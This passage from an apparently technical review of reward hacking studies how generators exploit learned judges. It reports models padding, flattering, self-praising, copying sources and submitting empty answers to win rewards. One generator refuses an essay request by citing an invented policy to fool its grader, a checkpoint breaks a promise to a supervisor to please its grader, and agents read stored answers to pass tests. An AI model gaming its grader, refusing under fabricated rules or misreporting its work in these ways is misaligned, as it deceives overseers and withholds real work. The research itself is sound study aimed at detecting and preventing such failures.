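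The theory suggests increasing K in step with log M. With ten times as many labels, K could then rise by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples.

This law describes the peak gold reward, but not how the reward falls with further optimisation. The judge in the construction scores each output at its expected gold reward given the labels, so its proxy and gold rewards agree on average. Optimising against it too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower the gold reward, unlike optimising against the judges that Gao and colleagues trained.

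A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the judges had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The generator wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each judge reached.

With the smallest judge and noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Returns to labelling therefore clearly diminish very fast. When noise flipped a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest judge slightly better than √log M did, but statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger judges when the labels were noiseless.

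The margin is narrow because the two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where a straight line in log M accounts for about 99.8% of the variation in √log M. The choice of curve also makes little difference to the predicted gain from collecting more labels. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add 30% of the gain made since 600 if the gain is linear in √log M, and 37% if it is linear in log M.

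If the gain is proportional to √log M, each tenfold increase in M adds less than the one before. The table also shows the reading time for separate pairs of 1,000-word stories, at eight minutes a pair.

| Comparisons | Reading time (hours) | Increase in gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 400 | – |
| 30,000 | 4,000 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 40,000 | 11% |
| 3,000,000 | 400,000 | 9% |

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the full law. First, the researchers added labels by adding prompts, from two in the smallest judge dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Second, the fits test only the dependence on M. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats, so under the simple formula the peaks would level off at about 3,000 comparisons, but the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000. The full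 theory is consistent with this if only a small share of the labelled outputs is relevant to any one prompt, but nobody measured that share.

### Judges that answer in text

The judges in those experiments output a number, but a judge can also write its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested both kinds of written verdict on short stories. Its gold model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold model then labelled the data for smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges learned to name the better story immediately, and half learned to reason first.

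The generators had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with an online form of DPO. At each step, the generator wrote two new stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the generator trained on the result unless the two verdicts cancelled out.

The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but they were usually worse as sources of reward. In seven of eight matched settings, the generator trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak score under the gold model. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Each setting had only one run per kind of judge, and in three of the eight the difference was within the estimated error.

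Generators trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by 130 points on average against 60. In one run, the judge's own rating of the generator rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

More training could make a judge more accurate but worse at training a generator. A reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps agreed with the gold labels 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the version saved after 300 steps, but the earlier version trained the better generator.

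Making the judge larger helped, even when it was already larger than the generator. Among judges that answered immediately, going from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised a 4-billion-parameter generator's peak from 1,488 to 1,719. Reasoning judges improved less steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Generator size also mattered, unlike in Gao and colleagues' results. Against the same reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter one at about step 130.

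These results don't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. The immediate judges learned to imitate the gold verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final verdict may teach reasoning that works on familiar stories and fails on new ones, but they did not test this.

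Another way to scale a text-writing judge is to sample several judgements and combine them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) adds up the marks from as many as 32 samples and trains a second model to filter out poor judgements. Taking 5 or 16 votes made the story judges only modestly more accurate. Raychev and colleagues used a single judgement per ordering during generator training to save computation.

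### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

The gap between accuracy and usefulness also appears with judges that output numbers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the standard test of judges, found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-n performance well, but that results in reinforcement learning depended heavily on whether the judge and the generator came from the same family of models.

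A generator in training keeps changing, and a fixed benchmark contains neither its prompts nor its current answers. Shang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse guide to how much it would improve a generator than its accuracy on the training prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was even negatively correlated with improvement.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a judge's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that an accurate judge can train a generator slowly if it gives all the generator's outputs similar scores. A less accurate judge with more widely spread scores may improve the generator more in the same number of steps.

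### When the gold standard is fooled

Every gold reward in these experiments came from a model, so a generator can learn to exploit the gold model's errors as well as the judge's. The gold reward then rises while real quality falls.

This happened in an experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. With judges that gave a mark immediately, the gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold reward kept rising to the end of training, so overoptimisation appeared to have disappeared.

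When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, a generator trained this way refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a false end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned this exact request. The gold model gave the answer 9, the highest possible mark. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this generator's outputs, and all of them used this strategy. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to warn against it did not help. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this generator's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of comparisons.

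The reasoning judges probably passed on the gold model's weaknesses, because they had learned by imitating its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage, the smaller judge's agreement with the gold model fell only slightly, from 85.9 to 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. But generators trained against the new judges showed the usual rise and fall.

This may also explain why reasoning judges did better here and worse in Raychev and colleagues' study. In each study, the better judges worked the same way as the gold model, which reasoned first here and answered immediately in theirs. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could account for part of their result. When a different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. A high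 gold rating did not guarantee variety, since in one setting the higher-rated generator opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

Gao and colleagues' gold model also had visible flaws. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten draws, a small judge picked the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 draws, it picked a description of a tornado, scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the right answer.

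The general shape of the measured curves is therefore more reliable than the amount of optimisation they suggest is safe. If the judge and the gold model share a blind spot, the gold reward will peak later than readers' opinion of the stories, or never fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also points out that comparing mean rewards misses disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most. To find the peak for a story generator, developers would need readers to grade stories from several points in the training run, including some of those the judge scored highest.

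## Which flaws generators exploit, and how to find them first

The highest-scoring outputs of a training run show how the generator earned its scores, but the run may already have gone wrong by the time anyone reads them. Generators trained on different tasks have exploited many of the same flaws, so developers can check a judge for those flaws before training starts.

### Length, formatting and rewording

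People often prefer longer answers, and judges learn this preference from their labels. The bias is common enough that many evaluations now control for length, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

Not all judges favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured the biases of five language-model judges on a scale where zero means no preference. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers. Style biases were larger overall, from 0.10 to 0.76, and mostly favoured markdown over plain prose.

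*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a generator that exploited this preference by accident. The generator adopted headings, bullet points and bold text, which led the GPT-4o judge to mark wrong answers as correct. This made it appear to have improved at SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The behaviour never came back after the developers switched to a simpler training judge.

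A generator can also pad its answers with facts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that counts supported claims and gives little weight to relevance. The generator raised its reward by adding true but irrelevant claims, and did so again in a repeat run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the reward for biographies is based on a weighted sum of scores for correctness, detail and writing quality. Such a sum lets a generator make up for lower correctness by adding detail.

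Rewording alone can raise a score. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested AI reviewers on scientific papers whose abstracts were reworded without changing their content. The strongest attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. It raised acceptance ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with one reviewer model and 0.88 with another, and cost about a dollar per paper. The reviewers also gave higher marks for soundness, although the research was the same.

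*MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on agents that process long texts, found frequent reward hacking in early experiments and then began checking every answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length. It also uses a different judge for the final evaluation, so that exploits of the training judge don't inflate the results.

### Flattery, keywords and self-praise

Many judges score outputs against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Developers who train generators with these judges have reported answers that flatter the user or praise themselves. A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built CHERRL, an environment in which they plant one known bias at a time.

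One judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge checks for a single trait and adds 0.5 to the reward if the trait is present. The four traits are particular words, a set layout, phrases that bless the reader, and explicit self-praise. The score without the bonus stands in for the gold reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. They tested four traits on each dataset, for eight settings in total. In six, the generator learned to collect the bonus while the clean score fell or levelled off. It never exploited blessings on the instruction-following tasks or layout on the medical questions, perhaps because those traits were too rare there for the generator to discover them during training.

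This table gives results for generators trained on the instruction-following tasks.

| Training reward | Instruction-following benchmark | Writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 4.5 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a set layout | 27.3 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 3.9 |

Every bonus left the generator worse at following instructions than before training. On the medical benchmark, training on the clean score raised the result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

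On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, however, the generator that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following tasks scored higher than the one trained without a bonus (10.5 against 8.5). A language model grades Arena-Hard by comparing answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader shares some of the planted preferences.

The planted biases are simpler than natural ones, and a bonus of 0.5 is large. The clean score also comes from a language model with biases of its own. The experiment shows how a generator responds to a known flaw, but not how often real judges have flaws of that size.

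### Answers with no content

Some judges accept answers to mathematics problems that contain no mathematics. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. For each of 471 problems, they submitted answers such as a single punctuation mark or a phrase that introduces reasoning but gives none.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts one punctuation mark | Accepts a bare opening phrase |
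|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7 billion | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | not measured | 85% | 3% |

The smallest judge was the hardest to fool, and the largest accepted the punctuation mark most often. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict the failures either. Qwen3.8, a newer 27-billion-parameter model, accepted each trick answer on at most 1.5% of the problems.

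Self-praise worked here too. Another judge, Qwen2.5-Math, accepted a bare assertion of correctness on 90% of the problems. All these judges were given the right answer. A story judge usually has no reference, so it has even less to check a text's self-praise against.

### Copying the source to appear faithful

In retrieval-augmented generation, a generator answers questions from documents that a search system has retrieved. Judges often score how faithful these answers are to the documents. Many do this without a correct answer to compare with, so a generator can score well by copying from the documents, even if the copied passage doesn't answer the question.

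*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) trained generators of this kind with GRPO and a related method, using easily computed word-matching measures to approximate what faithfulness judges reward. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, accuracy averaged 0.21 after training, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Across twelve retrained generators, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge with no reference answer would still have rated the copies as highly faithful.

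The accuracy figures count only answers the generator states itself, so an output that copies a passage and never answers counts as wrong. Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from missing answers. When a generator stated its answer before copying, the copying added clutter but left the answer intact. Training also led generators to repeat the question inside tags, which didn't reduce accuracy.

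A formatting penalty meant to prevent gaming made copying worse. Nagori tested a cleaning step and the penalty in all four combinations, each with the same six random seeds. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the penalty. This may be because text copied from a published abstract is already tidy, so copying easily avoids the penalty.

Missing scores can also hide the problem. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure, returned no score for 28% to 41% of the answers from generators that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. An average of the remaining scores covers fewer answers, and those may not be representative.

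Penalising copying may just lead to another exploit. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defences only move the reward hacking elsewhere. The paper also describes a vacuity test, which gives no credit for sentences that are trivially true given the question alone.

### Answers that persuade people

Optimisation can exploit people's judgement as well as a model's. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

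Approval rates alone cannot show whether a model has become more accurate or only more convincing. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 75% with no change in accuracy. The judge then learns from labels that contain more errors, and the added errors all favour the persuasive style.

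A fooled judge can also mislead the people who rely on it. Gal warns that inflated AI reviews could lead editors to accept papers they would otherwise reject.

### Generators that reason about the grader

A generator can exploit a judge without any internal model of it, because training makes whatever scored well more common. But some language models now reason explicitly about what the grader, the process that scores their outputs, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

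Ordinary tests cannot measure reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions when the grader rewards what they intended. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers completing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

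The models were two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so training may have made the model's honesty depend on whether it predicted a reward for being honest.

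A second experiment used trivial choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, although the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack shifted its behaviour 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

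Reading a model's written reasoning would catch only some attempts to please the grader. In evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Models may also recognise that they are being evaluated. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user's preference.

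The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ, but it means reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

A generator of this kind could find flaws in a learned judge without relying on chance, by guessing what the judge scores highly and trying it.

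### Which flaw comes first

A judge may have many flaws, but a training run usually exploits only one or two. In the CHERRL experiments, every planted bias earned the same bonus, but hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so the size of the bonus cannot explain why generators found some flaws sooner than others.

Wang and colleagues linked the timing of hacking to how often each trait accompanied good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio, the odds of finding the trait in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratios were 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise. Hacking began at steps 116, 301 and 478 respectively. Training for real quality probably makes a trait more common if good answers tend to have it, so the generator finds the bonus sooner.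 The medical runs showed the same pattern, but there were only six runs in total.

Lyu and colleagues predict the first exploited flaw from two things that developers can measure before training. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. If the generator writes N outputs per step, produces the pattern at rate p and the judge's false-positive rate for it is FPR, then

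exposure = N × p × FPR.

Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

Suppose a story generator writes 64 stories per step, and the judge accepts any story that scores above a fixed mark. These invented rates describe three flaws.

| Pattern in a bad story | How often the generator produces it | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure per step |
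|---|---|---|---|
| A closing note that praises the story | 0.5% | 90% | 0.29 |
| A moral spelled out at the end | 4% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Padding to twice the usual length | 12% | 15% | 1.15 |

The closing note fools the judge most easily, and padding is the flaw the generator produces most often. But the spelled-out moral has the highest exposure, so training will probably exploit it first.

### Testing the prediction

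Lyu and colleagues varied how often a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced each of 14 known patterns, including the empty answers described above, to test whether producing a pattern more often causes the generator to exploit it. The generator trained on mathematics problems. A language-model judge gave the only reward, and a separate rule-based checker recorded whether the answers were correct.

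Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the untrained generator contained one of the patterns, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given a total exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the generator on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the generator, so every pattern had each share once, regardless of how easily it fooled the judges.

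They then measured how often each version produced the patterns and recorded the exposures before training. The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs, each with 300 steps of 256 answers. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

That happened in 12 runs, and exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in all 12. The table also shows the chance that each measure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the four main judges. Guessing gives 0.5.

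| Measure | First pattern named correctly | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern, like the spelled-out moral in the story example, had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

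Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation began. In the main runs, this took roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, or about 70 steps for a pattern with an exposure of 4. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to be exploited within the 300 steps.

The seeded patterns together replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain. The researchers therefore ran six more experiments, each with only two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure predicted the result correctly in all six experiments. False-positive rate alone was wrong in the four runs designed to test it, and frequency alone was wrong in the other two.

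In four further runs, a rule rejected one of the patterns. Exposure predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first in three of these runs, and false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the rule rejected the pattern the generator had previously exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the generator exploited something else.

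### Why hard prompts matter

Generators exploited the judges in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both. The difference probably comes from GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group.

If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

√[ 7(1 − q) / 8q ].

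On a hard problem, the judge might accept two of the eight answers, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of 1.62 (dividing by seven when calculating the standard deviation). On an easy problem, it might accept five, and each gets an advantage of only 0.72. A false acceptance therefore changes the generator much more on a hard problem, where few correct answers are accepted alongside it.

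The same comparison determines whether training makes a pattern more common. On average, it does so only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than the generator's other answers. Suppose the judge in the story example accepts 25% of all stories but only 15% of padded ones. Training then makes padding rarer, despite its exposure of 1.15. Lyu and colleagues found that subtracting the average acceptance rate from the false-positive rate, then rescaling and weighting by frequency, raised the separation from 0.974 to 0.993.

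### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In one of the two-pattern runs, the judge accepted a punctuation mark 69% of the time and a bare opening phrase 86% of the time. The generator produced the punctuation mark almost four times as often as the phrase and exploited it first, at step 40. By step 50 it was also exploiting the phrase, which had replaced the punctuation mark by the end of training.

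At the start of that run, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so either pattern could grow. Once punctuation marks filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, and only a pattern accepted more often than that could still grow. In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In the story example, the self-praising note would eventually displace the spelled-out moral, as long as the generator still wrote such a note occasionally.

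A trick that works on every prompt is particularly hard to train away. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows this with a tiny model that learns single-digit multiplication. When a wrong answer was specific to one problem, training tended to suppress it. This suppression weakened as more problems shared the same wrong answer, and disappeared when all of them did, even though the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same. Content-free answers and self-praise are tricks that work across prompts, because they don't depend on the question.

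The evidence for exposure comes from one small generator, one kind of task and patterns the researchers already knew about. Seeding also differs from how such habits arise naturally, and the 12 exploited runs in the main experiment started from only three versions of the generator. A larger model might find patterns that nobody has listed. If it also reasons about its grader, it might start using a pattern it had never produced before, midway through training.

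### Testing a judge before training

Accuracy on a fixed test set reveals little about these risks. In the table of predictors, it did worse than guessing, partly because a judge has only one accuracy figure, which cannot distinguish between the judge's different flaws. Accuracy also ranked the judges badly. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), yet generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

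Judges with similar accuracy can produce quite different generators, according to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore measure both whether a judge picks the right answer and how well its written reasoning agrees with people's reasons.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how to build benchmarks that predict overoptimisation. They recommend comparing right and wrong answers that differ in little besides correctness, using many answers of each kind per prompt, and drawing them from a variety of models. But the designs that best predicted overoptimisation predicted some other aspects of performance less well, so they advise against choosing a benchmark only for how well it predicts overoptimisation.

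Developers can estimate exposure directly and with little effort. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from each generator on each set of problems, about 5% of the number a generator writes in a training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. For stories, developers could take exemplars that readers have already called poor, add one suspect trait to each, and count how many the judge now accepts. This needs little new reading, provided the trait doesn't improve the stories.

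This works only for flaws that somebody has thought of, but an automated search may find others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes experiments where a language model repeatedly rewrites a generator's instructions to raise the proxy reward. In one case, the reward favoured agreement with an earlier answer, right or wrong. The best instructions raised the proxy reward to 0.86 with a true reward of only 0.40, and they stated in plain English that the reward "prioritizes consistency over accuracy". The developers had suggested looking for hacks, which suits an audit. A person can read such instructions, unlike a change in a generator's weights.

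The software around the judge needs testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a code judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The system replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, after which the judge's replies contained no ratings and the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the reference scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the change. A story pipeline that recorded "fair" whenever it couldn't find a rating in the judge's reply would have a similar flaw, since a poor story could gain a tier by causing the judge to reply without one.

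In another of Wahi's cases, agents found stored answers in their environment and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. Part of the remedy is to add test cases that cannot be passed legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

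## Limiting the optimiser and hardening a fixed judge

Developers often freeze the judge before training the generator, then try to limit the damage from the judge's errors. They can restrict how much training changes the generator, change how training uses the judge's scores, or combine several judges. They can also train the judge on known exploits before freezing it.

### The KL penalty

The most common restriction is a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Training then maximises

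(average score) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy for this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where r(y) is the judge's score for output y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. It also has the form of Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the reference policy is the prior, the scores are the evidence, and training approximates the posterior.

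For every β points by which one story outscores another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Suppose the reference policy writes fair stories 90% of the time and good ones 9.9%. The other 0.1% are poor stories that end with a note praising the story. The gold rewards are 1 for fair stories, 2 for good ones and 0 for poor ones, but the judge scores them 0, 2 and 5.

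| β | Fair | Good | Self-praising | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 1% | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 51% | 41% | 8% | 1.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 0.41 | 5.2 |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 helps because good stories gain more probability than self-praising ones. At β = 0.5, the self-praising stories' three-point lead over good ones multiplies their relative probability by e⁶, or about 400, and they dominate the output. The penalty holds back good and overrated stories alike, so its usefulness depends entirely on choosing β well. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests relaxing the penalty as the number of labels grows. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues warned they might be, Z is infinite and there is no optimum at any β.

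Experiments differ on how much the penalty helps. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that raising its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the generator's win rate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve gold reward at a given divergence. These findings are compatible, because a stronger penalty leaves the generator at a smaller divergence after the same amount of training. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

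A penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation can also prevent much of the improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation against a single judge, and the final gold reward was considerably lower as a result.

Keeping a model close to the reference policy in one stage of training may increase reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines models that train first on fixed data, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and then on their own scored outputs. A stronger penalty in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, when the hacking came from outputs unlike the judge's training data.

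### Stopping early and drawing fewer samples

Early stopping needs no change to the objective. Developers save the generator at intervals and keep the last version saved before the gold reward began to fall. The peak can come early. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), generators trained with conventional judges were best after about 50 steps in a simulated setting and about 80 on real preference data.

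The peak is hard to find. Readers could grade 50 stories from each of ten saved versions, which would take about 33 hours. That is practical once, but developers may have to repeat it for every run. Early stopping also doesn't help if the generator learns an exploit before it has learned much else.

In best-of-n, the equivalent restriction is to keep n small. With the same three kinds of story, best-of-16 returns a good story 80% of the time and a self-praising one 1.6% of the time, for an average gold reward of 1.78. Best-of-1,000 returns a self-praising story 63% of the time, and the average gold reward falls to 0.74.

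Best-of-16 does better here than any setting of β in the table. It uses only the order of the scores, so a self-praising story gains nothing from leading by three points instead of a tenth of a point. Under the KL penalty, a larger lead makes the story exponentially more likely. Best-of-16's advantage depends on the exploit being rare, because best-of-n will almost always return an overrated story if the generator writes one every few draws.

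### Quantilisation

A quantiliser doesn't take the highest-scoring output at all. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y) / q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea. Jessica Taylor proposed it for agents whose stated goal leaves out something people care about, such as a stock-trading agent that ignores whether it causes a market crash.

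The protection comes from dividing by q, which means no output can become more than 1/q times as probable as before, however highly the judge scores it. With q = 0.1, self-praising stories can rise from 0.1% to at most 1%. In the example, the top tenth consists of the good stories and the self-praising ones, so the average gold reward is 1.98. This is near-perfect partly because the example uses convenient numbers. With q = 0.01, self-praising stories make up a tenth of the output, and with q = 0.001 they make up all of it.

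Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee that Taylor proved. Suppose the gold reward equals the proxy reward minus a hidden cost that is never negative, and this cost averages k under the reference policy. Then

gold reward of the quantiliser ≥ its proxy reward − k/q.

If the hidden harm averages 0.02 points across all outputs, it can average at most 0.2 points in the top tenth. This bound holds even if all the harm falls on the outputs the judge scores highest, and no other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions.

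The assumption about hidden costs is restrictive because it allows the judge to overrate outputs but never to underrate them. A weaker guarantee still holds if the judge can underrate an output only by a limited amount. Carey proves that without such a limit, only plain imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

Carey tested the method on two control tasks and a pinball game. The quantilisers learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts, and the comparison agents learned either to imitate all the attempts or to maximise the proxy. All the maximising agents gamed the proxy, and the quantilisers beat them on true reward in all three tasks. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the agent that imitated all the attempts in one control task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than that agent in the other control task and in pinball, the only task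 where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilisers learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, and they imitated the chosen ones imperfectly.

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the question of where to get a trustworthy distribution to sample from. For stories, the natural choice is the reference policy, so the method can only select from what that model already writes. If fewer than one in a thousand of the model's stories are good, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will return a good story less than 1% of the time.

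### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

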